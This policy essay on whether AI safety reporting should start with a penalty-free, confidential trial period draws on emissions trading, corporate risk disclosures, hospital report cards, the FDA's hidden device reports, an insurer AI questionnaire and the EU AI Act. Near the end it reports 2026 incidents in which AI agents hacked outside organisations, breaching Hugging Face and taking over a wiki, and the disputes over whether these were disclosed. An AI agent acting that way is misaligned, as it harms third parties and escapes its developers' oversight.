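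They also found about 107 million tonnes more emissions than they would have expected without the system, and suggested that uncertainty about the future rules might be responsible. A company that thinks its current emissions will determine its future free allowances has a reason not to cut emissions. A regulator that announces it will measure AI developers' progress against their first reports would create a similar incentive. A developer could set a very loose first safety threshold, knowing it could tighten it later and take credit.

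A ban on saving allowances kept the surplus from carrying over directly into the next phase. The trial had also replaced guesses with verified emissions data for 2005, which the European Commission used to cut the limits that countries proposed for 2008 to 2012. The new overall limit was about 6.5% below the 2005 level. Poland and Estonia challenged the cuts, and an EU court ruled in 2009 that the Commission had gone too far in replacing their figures with its own. So better data made a higher standard possible, but the Commission also needed clear legal authority to impose it.

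This depended on independent checks of each plant's emissions. AI has no equivalent of a verified tonne of emissions, and a year of unverified reports about dangerous capabilities would not give a regulator a much better baseline than it started with.

### How much companies rewrite their risk disclosures

Since late 2005, most companies listed in the United States have had to describe their main risks in their annual reports. These descriptions resemble an AI capability report more than a count of insurance claims does. Researchers have measured how much companies revise such filings by comparing the wording of each one with that of the previous one.

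Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, compared American companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014. Companies tended to repeat their earlier wording, and changes were often a sign of trouble. Buying shares in companies whose reports changed little and shorting those whose reports changed a lot would have earned up to 1.88% a month after adjusting for risk. Changes to the risk section were especially informative. Investors mostly failed to notice changes in the reports at first, perhaps because so much of the text was familiar.

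A repeated disclosure may be accurate if the company's risks haven't changed. *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications* (Brown and Tucker, 2011) found that companies rewrote more of the section in which managers discuss their results after larger changes in their business. But the revisions got smaller over the years, even as the sections got longer. An AI developer whose models change greatly from one year to the next should have much more to rewrite than a typical manufacturer, so a nearly identical second report would be a bad sign.

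The threat of lawsuits seems to affect how much companies revise their disclosures. Before 2005, describing risks was largely voluntary, and a good description gave companies some protection if their forecasts turned out to be wrong. Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, found that during that period companies at greater risk of being sued listed more risks, changed the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably. After disclosure became mandatory, the other companies improved and the gap narrowed. This gives some support to opponents of a waiver, since the companies at greater risk of being sued did better when reporting was optional. It also suggests that a duty to report can improve reporting by companies that face little risk of lawsuits.

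### Raising the standard on a schedule

Supporters of a trial period can reply that a regulator doesn't have to keep its first form. It can set dates for raising the standard, as the EU did with its successive trading phases and higher fine, or revise the form every year, as insurance regulators do. The practice rounds for insurers' risk self-assessments also gave regulators a chance to ask for more before the first official filings. A schedule shifts the burden of argument from those who want to improve the form to those who want to delay the next step. Without one, the consumer groups that wanted more from the MCAS spent years making the same requests.

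The review schedule has to cover confidentiality as well as content. NAIC working groups could change the MCAS form each year, but no one had set a date for reconsidering whether to publish each company's data.

Early filings and forms also persist under rules that have no trial period. American companies repeated their risk disclosures under full liability. Lender-placed insurance, which a lender buys when a borrower's own cover lapses, joined the MCAS in 2018, when most states already required the filing. In April 2025, after regulators had collected the data for about seven years, the Center for Economic Justice (2025) wrote that every company had a problem with the reporting because the form had no field for cover that expired at the end of its term. A practice round with a few insurers would probably have exposed the missing field before anyone had to file.

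## Does secrecy weaken the pressure to improve? Evidence from medicine

Anyone designing a no-penalty trial period for AI reporting has to decide separately whether to keep the reports secret, because regulators can offer either protection without the other. Insurance commissioners can act on risk self-assessments that the public never sees, while the SEC limited liability for machine-readable financial statements that anyone could read.

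Medicine offers an experiment on whether publicity leads organisations to improve, and some weaker evidence on whether it leads them to disclose less.

### The Wisconsin hospitals

The Alliance is a group of employers in Madison, Wisconsin, that buys health care for its members' staff. In autumn 2001 it published a comparison of 24 local hospitals, rating each better than expected, as expected or worse than expected on deaths and complications in several kinds of care. The Alliance listed the best hospitals first and put the report in the Madison newspaper, and some employers sent it to workers' homes.

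Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, built an experiment around this report. They randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own results or no report. Seven of these hospitals lacked usable data, which left 115 in the study. About nine months later, the researchers asked hospital managers about their efforts to improve. They checked the hospitals' results again after two years for a follow-up, *Hospital Performance Reports* (2005).

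| Measure | Published results | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement activities in maternity care, out of seven | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvement activities in cardiac care, out of four | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Low scorers in maternity care that were working to reduce bleeding after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low scorers in maternity care that were still worse than expected two years later | 1 of 8 | Two-thirds of 15 | Slightly under two-thirds of 12 |

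Managers who received a private report learned as much about their own hospital's maternity results as managers whose results appeared in the newspaper, although they learned less about other hospitals. Yet most of the privately informed managers whose hospitals scored low on bleeding did not act on the problem.

Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays and found no shift of patients from the low-rated hospitals to the better ones. But people remembered the ratings. Before publication, 40% of those surveyed could identify a low-rated hospital. Soon afterwards, 63% of those who had come across the report could do so, and after two years the figure was 46%. The hospitals seem to have been protecting their reputations more than their sales. Patients may have stayed partly because most doctors in the area worked with only one hospital, so changing hospitals also meant changing doctors.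 Business customers can usually switch AI suppliers more easily, so publicity might reduce a developer's sales as well as damage its reputation.

The experiment had some weaknesses. The researchers didn't randomly choose the 24 hospitals in the published report, and years of dealing with the Alliance may have made those hospitals more responsive. Only eight of them had low maternity scores. The survey also relied on hospitals' own accounts of their improvement work, and managers at hospitals with published results were more likely to answer it.

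In the follow-up, when the researchers adjusted for hospital size, private reports worked about as well as published ones, and both worked better than no report. Publication did better again only after the researchers excluded one large hospital, the only one in the published group whose rating had fallen. Removing the worst case from a group makes that group look better. The results therefore support giving hospitals some kind of feedback and suggest that publication adds something for the worst performers.

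Other research supports this conclusion to varying degrees. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, counted nearly a dozen studies and found fairly consistent evidence that publication leads to more improvement work. A review, *Public reporting of provider performance*, called the effect real but small, and suggested it was small partly because most early report cards rated nearly everyone average. Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) studied 11 communities where employers had rated hospitals. Some report cards led to improvements, but others had less effect because hospitals and employers disagreed about matters such as how to measure quality and whether to publish the results.

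Hibbard and colleagues thought publication would work only if many people saw the report, readers could tell at once which hospitals were best and worst, and hospitals expected another report within a year or two. Many AI capability reports would not meet the second condition, because few readers could tell from a long document on a developer's website whether that developer is more careful than its rivals.

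### What publicity does to candour

The Alliance's ratings came from records that hospitals already sent to the state, so a hospital could not avoid a bad rating by withholding information. An AI developer writes its own report and can leave things out. The Wisconsin results therefore support publishing outside measurements, such as an independent evaluator's test results, more than they support publishing a developer's account of its own mistakes.

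Even in Wisconsin, 15% of the hospitals in the published report said they expected better scores only because they would change how they coded cases, though 62% mentioned efforts to improve care. Managers at the lowest-scoring hospitals in that report were also the most doubtful that the data were valid. Hospitals whose results stayed private showed no such pattern.

The main argument for secrecy is that people who see something go wrong often tell nobody. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health workers and found that about 45% had encountered harm or other problems involving a medical device, but only about 17% had ever reported any. The results varied widely between surveys, so these averages are rough. Confidential reporting within a hospital can reveal some unreported incidents, particularly harmless ones, which made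 up most of the reports in the hospital study mentioned earlier.

But confidentiality doesn't get everything reported. CEPR, a Washington think tank, cites a federal finding that hospitals' internal incident systems captured only about 14% of the harm to a sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Pilots' reports to NASA are a more encouraging example, but those pilots were also protected from punishment and reported to an independent agency.

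Douglas Kwazneski, an American surgeon, was removing an appendix when the stapler that was supposed to cut and seal the tissue locked up. He searched the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s public database of device failures and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had either had a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* later revealed that the FDA had been receiving reports of these malfunctions all along, but had let a manufacturer file them where surgeons couldn't see them.

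### The hidden device reports

Manufacturers normally send the FDA a separate report on each death, serious injury or malfunction, and the agency puts the reports in its public database. Under a programme called alternative summary reporting, a manufacturer could ask for an exemption for well-known problems and instead send the FDA a spreadsheet, usually every quarter. Jeff Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, said the programme began in 1997 and allowed staff to concentrate on new dangers (Shuren, in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*). A former official recalled that about 15 people were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical.

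The FDA granted 108 exemptions, covering devices such as breast implants, pacemaker leads and surgical staplers. By 2019 it had collected 5.7 million reports under these exemptions, about 40% of the device reports it had received over two decades, according to KFF Health News' *Medical Device Failures Brought To Light Now Bolster Lawsuits And Research*. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000.

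Manufacturers weren't supposed to report deaths through the programme, except some involving certain heart valves. But Medical Xpress (2019) reported that the hidden database contained 176 deaths, about a third of which did not fit the exception.

The database was so obscure that Robert Califf, who had led the FDA a few years earlier, said he had never heard of it. The FDA published the list of exempt devices when the programme was small but later stopped, so doctors had no way of knowing that the public figures were incomplete. The missing reports also made it hard to compare companies, because one that reported everything publicly could look more dangerous than one that didn't. Medtronic, which owns the stapler maker Covidien, used the exemption, while its main competitor, Ethicon, said it did not. A former device company manager told KFF Health News that a sales representative could show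 doctors only the public reports.

The programme came to light in March 2019, after KFF Health News, then called Kaiser Health News, followed up scattered references in public records and questioned the FDA for months. The head of the agency at first had no immediate plans to release the reports. On May 2 the FDA announced that it would end the programme. Medtech Insight's *FDA Quietly Sunsetting Summary Reporting Program For Adverse Events* described the announcement as having little fanfare. In June the FDA revoked the last 13 exemptions and published the data.

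By then the FDA was also reconsidering its rules for staplers, which were in its lowest-risk category along with tongue depressors. KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* reported that the agency had received more than 56,000 undisclosed malfunction reports from 2011 to 2018, and that advisers recommended stricter regulation. The FDA moved staplers to a higher-risk category in 2021.

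The agency had held those reports for years without making this change, which suggests that secrecy reduces pressure on the regulator as well as on companies. However, the public database had recorded more than 400 deaths involving staplers since 2011, and the agency still had not changed the category before journalists drew attention to the problem.

The release also gave manufacturers more reason to fear publicity. Lorraine Bonner, a retired doctor in California, decided to sue Covidien after reading about the hidden reports. She believes the company might have designed safer staplers if the information had been public. Covidien denied her claims. Patients also brought class actions against the breast implant maker Allergan, criticising its use of the programme.

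A public database also doesn't guarantee timely reports. MedTech Dive described a study of about 4.4 million device reports from 2019 to 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% of them within the required 30 days and about 14% late, and the rest had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, and the researchers recommended more active enforcement. Even if publicity encourages companies to make safer products, it is a poor substitute for a penalty for late filing.

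### Private results before public ones

Secrecy can also be temporary. Medicare lets hospitals preview their results before it publishes them, and for some new measures it has first sent hospitals their results in confidence. In 2003, Hibbard and colleagues suggested a private first round after finding that the published report had caused anger and distrust among hospitals. They thought hospitals might react less negatively if they saw their results first.

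The Wisconsin experiment did not test a private preview followed by publication. Hospitals in its private group had no particular reason to expect anyone to publish their results later. A hospital that receives a preview knows that publication is coming, and it can correct mistakes in the data and start fixing real problems before its neighbours read about them. A preview may therefore keep much of the pressure that a permanently private report loses, provided hospitals believe that publication will happen on the stated date. The Alliance's hospitals expected a second public report within two years, and that expectation may have kept them working to improve even though the Alliance did not issue one during the follow-up.

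An AI regulator could do the same with the results of outside tests, showing them to developers privately in the first year and publishing them from the second year on. It would need to announce the plan to publish at the start. Otherwise, developers could argue, as insurers did, that a year of confidentiality was a reason to extend it.

### Publishing totals and names

A regulator can also keep the reports confidential but publish their overall findings and the names of the companies that filed. The FDA tried something similar in 2017, when it began requiring manufacturers with exemptions to also file a public report giving the number of events in each quarter's spreadsheet. Doctors could then see which company had filed and how many events it had counted, but to get the details they had to make a freedom of information request, which could take up to two years.

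The surgical stapler case is the best argument for this approach. Surgeons who saw 84 stapler reports in 2016 had no reason to suspect there were thousands more. A public list of the companies filing elsewhere would have given them one, without revealing anything about patients or product designs. NASA's safety bulletins show that an agency can also publish lessons from confidential reports without driving reporters away. But none of this evidence compares companies under this arrangement with similar companies under full publicity or full secrecy.

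Public report totals can also be misleading. Makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, could file a single public injury report with a confidential spreadsheet attached. One spreadsheet listed 1,175 injuries, all of which would have counted as one in a tally of public reports.

Similar problems continued after the FDA closed the old programme. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study in the medical journal The BMJ that found the agency was still allowing summary reports through exemptions it had not made public. In 57% of these reports, the manufacturer identified no problem with the device or its use. The study also found that 11% of the reports wrongly described a summary of several events as a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count. A regulator that publishes totals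 therefore has to check them and explain what they cover.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly report, starting in 2027, with anonymised, combined information about AI incidents. Adding company names would be difficult. If only developers with an incident have to file, naming those that filed would reveal who had one, and a company might keep quiet to stay off the list. Publishing the number of incidents at each company would also make the developer with the best monitoring look worst, because it would detect more of its incidents.

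One solution is to require every frontier developer to file a yearly statement, even if it has nothing to report. The regulator could then name everyone who filed without revealing who had an incident, and a missing name would mean only that a company had broken the filing rule. The regulator could also investigate developers that filed statements with nothing to report, where Kaplow and Shavell would direct most examinations.

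## Can a regulator promise that a trial has no consequences? The 2026 test of an AI questionnaire for insurers

In 2026, twelve American states tried out a questionnaire about how insurers use AI, running the trial through the NAIC. Insurers wanted a guarantee that their answers wouldn't lead to penalties. The NAIC didn't give one, although some states offered informal reassurance. The trial therefore reveals a lot about how hard it is for a regulator to reassure companies, but little about what they report when they feel safe.

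### What the questionnaire asks

An NAIC working group on big data and AI proposed the questionnaire in summer 2025 as the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. The group later renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. States choose whether to use the questionnaire and can change the questions. It is not a certification, a rating or a new law.

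Version 5.0, NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, has four parts, called exhibits.

| Exhibit | Subject | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| A | Extent of AI use | Number of AI systems in each area of the business, and of models that affect customers or finances |
| B | Governance | The board's role, who tests the systems, how the insurer checks its suppliers' AI |
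| C | High-risk models | Known limitations, date of the last test, past fines and investigations |
| D | Data | Use of 24 named types of data, such as driving behaviour, social media and facial recognition |

Suppose a car insurer uses AI to estimate repair costs from photographs, and an employee then approves or changes the estimate. In Exhibit A, the insurer would count this as a claims model with a direct effect on customers. In Exhibit B, it would say whether the people who tested its models were independent of those who built them. If it considers this model high-risk, it would give the date of the last test and the model's limitations in Exhibit C. In Exhibit D, it would say whether the photographs came from the insurer or a supplier.

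Insurers set their own criteria for what is high-risk, so a company could keep an embarrassing model out of Exhibit C by rating it moderate. Version 5.0 makes this harder by asking for a list of models with their risk ratings and an explanation of how the company rates them, although the company also writes that list.

### How the pilot ran

The pilot began in March 2026 and was due to run through September. NAIC's draft plan, *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), listed ten states, and California and Louisiana later joined. *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) reported that ten insurance companies would take part, but the minutes of the meeting it covered mention ten states instead.

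Each state chose its own insurers, generally ones based there, as the law firm Bressler noted in *Technological Advancements Are Top of Mind at the NAIC* (2026). The states coordinated so that no company would get several requests at once. They planned to include property, life and health insurers. They also planned to spend more time on systems that could seriously harm customers or an insurer's finances than on back-office software.

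Some states used the questionnaire in examinations they had already planned of an insurer's finances or its treatment of customers. Others sent it as a one-off, outside the usual examination process, according to the August minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). Regulators from the twelve states met almost weekly to compare their experiences, and they surveyed the participating companies about theirs.

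The form changed as a result. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a staff summary of version 5.0's changes, lists clearer definitions, a new question about how insurers make AI decisions explainable, and guidance that a regulator may stop after Exhibit A if a company's AI use poses little risk.

Insurers got some of the changes they wanted to the questionnaire's content. Trade associations had asked regulators to stop counting AI used for legal compliance and for services to insurance agents, and regulators had removed both categories by version 5.0. The life insurers' association also wanted to delete Exhibit D, which it considered too burdensome, but regulators declined to drop it before testing it. Mutual insurers wanted to exclude generalised linear models, a standard statistical technique used to estimate, for example, how a driver's age affects the chance of an accident. Regulators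 kept these models but gave them separate columns, so an examiner can see whether a company's "AI" consists mainly of ordinary statistics.

The timetable left little time to use the pilot's last results. The working group planned to publish version 5.0 for comment in September, while the pilot was still running, and to take comments on version 6.0 for just 14 days in October. It aimed to have the NAIC adopt a final version at its autumn meeting in November, for states to use voluntarily in 2027. A vote in favour would not oblige states to use the questionnaire, or settle whether they could penalise an insurer for what the answers revealed.

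Regulators have said far more about the process than about insurers' answers. Nathan Houdek, Wisconsin's insurance commissioner and the working group's chair, told the August meeting how states were using the form, and a Florida regulator praised their cooperation. Neither described how complete or frank the answers were. An Iowa regulator had expected a public report, but officials warned that some information might stay confidential, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test*.

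Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, spoke at the same August meeting about his own conversations with insurers, not about the pilot. When he asks how they control AI, they most consistently answer that a person stays involved, but he hasn't seen much documentation of this. He suggested asking for an example of a person challenging the system's result, changing it or stopping the process. An insurer that can't provide one may have a good policy that its staff don't follow.

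### What insurers wanted

In December 2025, trade associations for most kinds of insurance complained in a joint letter that the pilot was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, had no defined duration, and apparently allowed regulators to penalise companies for "negative" findings. They asked that participation be voluntary and that regulators use the answers only to develop the questionnaire. The NAIC had set a precedent by relying on volunteers in its practice rounds for risk self-assessments.

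ACLI, the life insurers' association, asked for more in its own letter, *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025). It wanted no "punitive compliance measures" during the pilot and no later use of the findings that would unfairly prejudice participating companies. The second request is harder to grant. An examiner who learns in May that an insurer hasn't tested its claims model for three years can set the questionnaire aside, but will probably remember to ask about testing at the next examination.

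### What regulators offered

Barbara Richardson of Arizona, which wasn't a pilot state, was the most sympathetic regulator on record. According to the December minutes (NAIC, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group*, 2025), she agreed that participation should be optional and suggested describing the pilot in the letters that notify insurers of an examination. But she objected to a general exemption from compliance findings and would have limited it to compliance issues "strictly related to Tool inquiries".

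Her wording leaves unclear which penalties regulators would waive, and an insurer would need to know that before deciding what to write in Exhibit C. The waiver could cover only mistakes in the report, such as miscounting the insurer's models. It could also cover violations that the insurer discloses in its answers, such as illegal discrimination by a pricing model.

Karin Gyger of the life insurers' association asked again in February whether the findings could lead to compliance penalties. The minutes, NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), record Houdek's view that the selected companies would have to take part. Miguel Romero of the NAIC's staff added that each state would decide. Neither ruled out penalties. The draft pilot plan stated that the pilot did not prevent states from taking other regulatory action on AI.

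Regulators had good reasons not to promise more. If an insurer's answers revealed that its software was wrongly rejecting claims, a regulator could hardly let that continue just because it had found out during a trial. Compulsory participation also avoids a weakness of the earlier practice rounds, in which the volunteers were probably better prepared than other insurers.

The nearest thing to a waiver appears in a law firm's advice, Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Request*. Foley knew of some regulators who were assuring participants that they would not use the pilot as a compliance tool, but it didn't name the states or say whether the assurances were in writing. The assurances suggest that some officials wanted to calm insurers, but they don't show that any state gave up its power to enforce the law.

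Despite these assurances, Foley told its clients to treat a request as an early examination, because their answers might influence what regulators examined later. The questionnaire supports this reading, since it says the answers should affect how regulators plan an examination, including its timing and extent. An insurer that admits to weak testing may therefore face a longer examination even if nobody fines it.

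### Secrecy that depends on an examination

States planned to keep the answers confidential under their powers to examine insurers. David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association thought these powers generally gave enough protection, but he warned that many states offer much less confidentiality when they review an insurer's proposed prices. He wanted regulators to use the questionnaire only in examinations.

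The powers that let a state keep insurers' answers secret are the same ones it uses to look for violations, so an insurer that wanted the full protection of an examination had to accept the risks of being examined. A state that sent the questionnaire outside the examination process might seem less threatening, but the insurer would then have to check which law, if any, kept its answers secret.

The life insurers' association proposed naming two NAIC model laws whose confidentiality rules would apply to every answer. Mary Block of Vermont objected to citing a model law that some states had never adopted, and the final wording relied on each state's own law. Foley therefore advised insurers not to assume their answers were confidential, and to identify the law that protected them and mark every document before sending it.

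Even complete secrecy would have left regulators free to act on the answers.

### Who a waiver binds

A full written waiver from Iowa would have bound only Iowa's insurance department, not those of other states where the insurer sells policies. The questionnaire also lets an insurer refer one state to answers it has already given another, which saves work but could expose a candid answer to a regulator who has not offered a waiver.

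Suppose an insurer is deciding whether to admit that it never checked a claims model for unfair discrimination. It thinks that if it does, its home state has a 30% chance of penalising it, and each of nine other states has a 3% chance. If the states decide independently, the chance that at least one of them penalises it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.97⁹, or about 47%. A completely reliable promise from the home state not to penalise it would reduce this to about 24%. The insurer may still prefer to say nothing, especially if a customer could also sue.

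The people making the promise also change. Michael Humphreys of Pennsylvania chaired the working group in 2025, when insurers first asked for protection, but Houdek had replaced him before the pilot began. A new commissioner may consider a predecessor's assurance a mistake.

Two of the pilot states have since moved towards further oversight. California's insurance department opened its own survey of insurers' AI use in November 2026, and Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reported that the replies, due on December 30, would help the department decide whether to add safeguards. On December 4, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported that Connecticut's proposal would also require insurers to have ways of halting unauthorised AI actions. Neither report connects these steps to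 anything an insurer disclosed in the pilot. New rules are not penalties, but that might not reassure an insurer that had hoped its answers would have no consequences.

The federal government may intervene too. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order seeking a single national framework for AI regulation. Hilton described the order as undermining the states' power, while Doug Ommen, Iowa's commissioner, maintained that federal law leaves insurance supervision to the states. The White House proposal for AI developers has the opposite gap, since it wouldn't bind the states.

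### How to make the promise firmer

A promise is worth more if it binds more of the people who could act on a report and is hard for them to withdraw.

| Form of promise | Who has to respect it | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken assurance | Often nobody | The official changes their mind |
| Letter or published policy | The agency, although a court may not enforce it | The agency issues a new one |
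| Signed agreement | Those who signed it | As its terms allow |
| Regulation | The agency that issued it | The agency repeals it through a formal procedure |
| State law | That state's agencies and courts | The legislature amends it |
| Federal law | Federal agencies, and states and courts where it covers them | Congress amends it |

The earlier cases used several of these forms. The FAA's waiver for pilots was a policy, so the agency's head could propose ending it in 1979. The FAA sets its terms for airline employees' reports in signed agreements, the SEC limited liability by regulation, and state laws protect insurers' risk self-assessments.

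Those state laws took years to pass, which is too long for a one-year trial. Legislators can avoid the delay by writing the waiver into the law that creates the reporting duty. They also need to make the protection for reports last longer than the trial, or a company that reports in month eleven may be protected for only a month.

The wording of the promise matters as much as its legal form. It should specify whether the regulator may act on the same facts if it learns them elsewhere, as the FAA can when radar shows a pilot's mistake. It should also state what happens if an answer reveals that people are in danger. A regulator that promises to ignore such an answer will probably break its word, and companies would then have reason to doubt the rest of the promise.

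Regulators could also collect less of the information that they would have to promise not to use. Houdek told insurers in February that they could send feedback on the pilot through a trade association if they were uncomfortable giving it directly. States could have collected some of the answers the same way, with the companies' names removed. Those answers would have shown whether insurers understood the questions, but if one revealed a dangerous model, the regulator wouldn't have known which insurer to call.

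## Does a year without fines delay accountability? The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI

The European Union wrote its penalty-free year into the AI Act, so developers, unlike American insurers, did not have to rely on an official's word. Companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other businesses build products on, have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. Before then, it could not investigate developers, order them to fix anything or fine them, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

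During that year, therefore, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, could neither fine developers nor make them answer its questions. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, pointed out that requests for information and access to models would become mandatory only in August, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The article's title indicates that fewer than a third of the office's staff worked on AI safety.

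WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine that developers escaped for a year as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation in California. Suspending a fine of that size could change a company's behaviour much more than suspending California's would.

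For some models the transition isn't over. Those already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What developers have to report

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, and must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay".

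In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice that turns these general duties into detailed commitments. Signing it is optional, but a developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory sends the AI Office a model report, which is a capability report that also explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing it would help to assess or reduce the risks.

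The code gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten to report a death. They then send updates and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

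The Commission also promised, in its published answers to questions about the code, not to treat a signatory that fell short in the first year as having broken its commitments. It would consider such a company "to act in good faith" and help it comply fully. From August 2026, it would enforce all the obligations, with fines. A company that knowingly hid an incident would have struggled to claim good faith, but the AI Office couldn't have fined it that year.

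### What the year produced

Most of the leading developers signed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused, complaining of legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Disputes about compliance began almost immediately. By September 2025, critics were questioning whether OpenAI's new GPT-5 model met the EU's requirements, according to Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*. The AI Office could ask OpenAI about it but had no power to demand documents.

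The Commission published its form for reporting serious incidents on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025), three months after developers first had to report them. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission also said filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This reassurance is weaker than a limit on how reports can be used, because the AI Office can still act on the facts a report contains.

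Some evidence suggests that OpenAI, an important signatory, was slow to prepare. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for OpenAI's framework for reporting serious incidents and found no information about one. In September 2026, more than a year after the duty took effect and about six weeks after fines became possible, OpenAI announced a new internal framework to speed up its reporting. The announcement may have been a response to the threat of fines, or mainly to the heavy public criticism OpenAI faced that month over incidents it hadn't disclosed.

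The AI Office doesn't publish the incident reports and model reports it receives, so outsiders can't tell how many it received during the year or how good they were. Most of what is known about individual filings comes from Commission spokespeople and from companies that chose to disclose that they had filed.

Those remarks sometimes conflict. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki. On 7 September, TNW cited a Reuters story in which Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the incident. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had not reported it. If the AI Office published even a list of the incidents companies had reported, readers could tell which account was right.

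Regnier would not give the date of the filing, according to TNW. A report sent in May would show that the company complied while it faced no fine. If the company filed in late August, after fines became possible and researchers had begun to expose the incident, that would suggest it reported because of that pressure.

### When the year ended

The waiver ended as planned, and about three weeks later, on 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes supervision during the first year as "very cooperative". According to Mätzler, the office now expected companies to have used that year to work out whether their models posed systemic risk, draft their documentation and either sign the code or meet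 its standards some other way. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

Not every developer got a request. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen explained this by saying the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. If companies that talked to the AI Office during the year faced fewer formal demands afterwards, they had a reason to cooperate even without the threat of a fine. But the Commission didn't name the recipients, so outsiders can't check whether the companies that received no request had been more open.

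The office also launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a channel for businesses that build on an AI model to report problems. These could have been useful a year earlier, since they don't depend on fines. They raise the chance that someone exposes a concealed incident, which in the model described earlier can be enough to make a company report.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organisations during the summer. Both companies had volunteered documents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), an account of the Euronews story. Public reports don't make clear whether the requests were part of the August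 round or came later. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that Virkkunen mentioned, among other subjects, whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

The office's judgement is one of the few pieces of direct evidence on how candid voluntary disclosure was. It suggests that relying on goodwill left important gaps, at least in the view of the regulator using the documents. Nobody has published the documents or explained what they lacked, so the gaps could range from a missing technical appendix to a serious omission.

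The Commission went back to both companies in November to ask, among other things, how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The reporting duty had begun fifteen months earlier, and a reporting system that worked well would already have given the Commission a count from two of the most closely watched developers.

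### Were the incidents reportable?

Much of the trouble comes from two gaps in the law. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and several of the 2026 incidents began in tests. It is also unclear how much harm an incident must cause to count as serious.

| Incident in 2026 | Reported to the AI Office? | Main doubt about the duty |
|---|---|---|
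| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, July | Yes | It began in an internal test, mostly with an unreleased model |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki, spring | Accounts conflict | No measurable harm |
| OpenAI agents use RubyGems, a software registry, May | No formal report by mid-September | OpenAI could not confirm that they tried to exploit security flaws |

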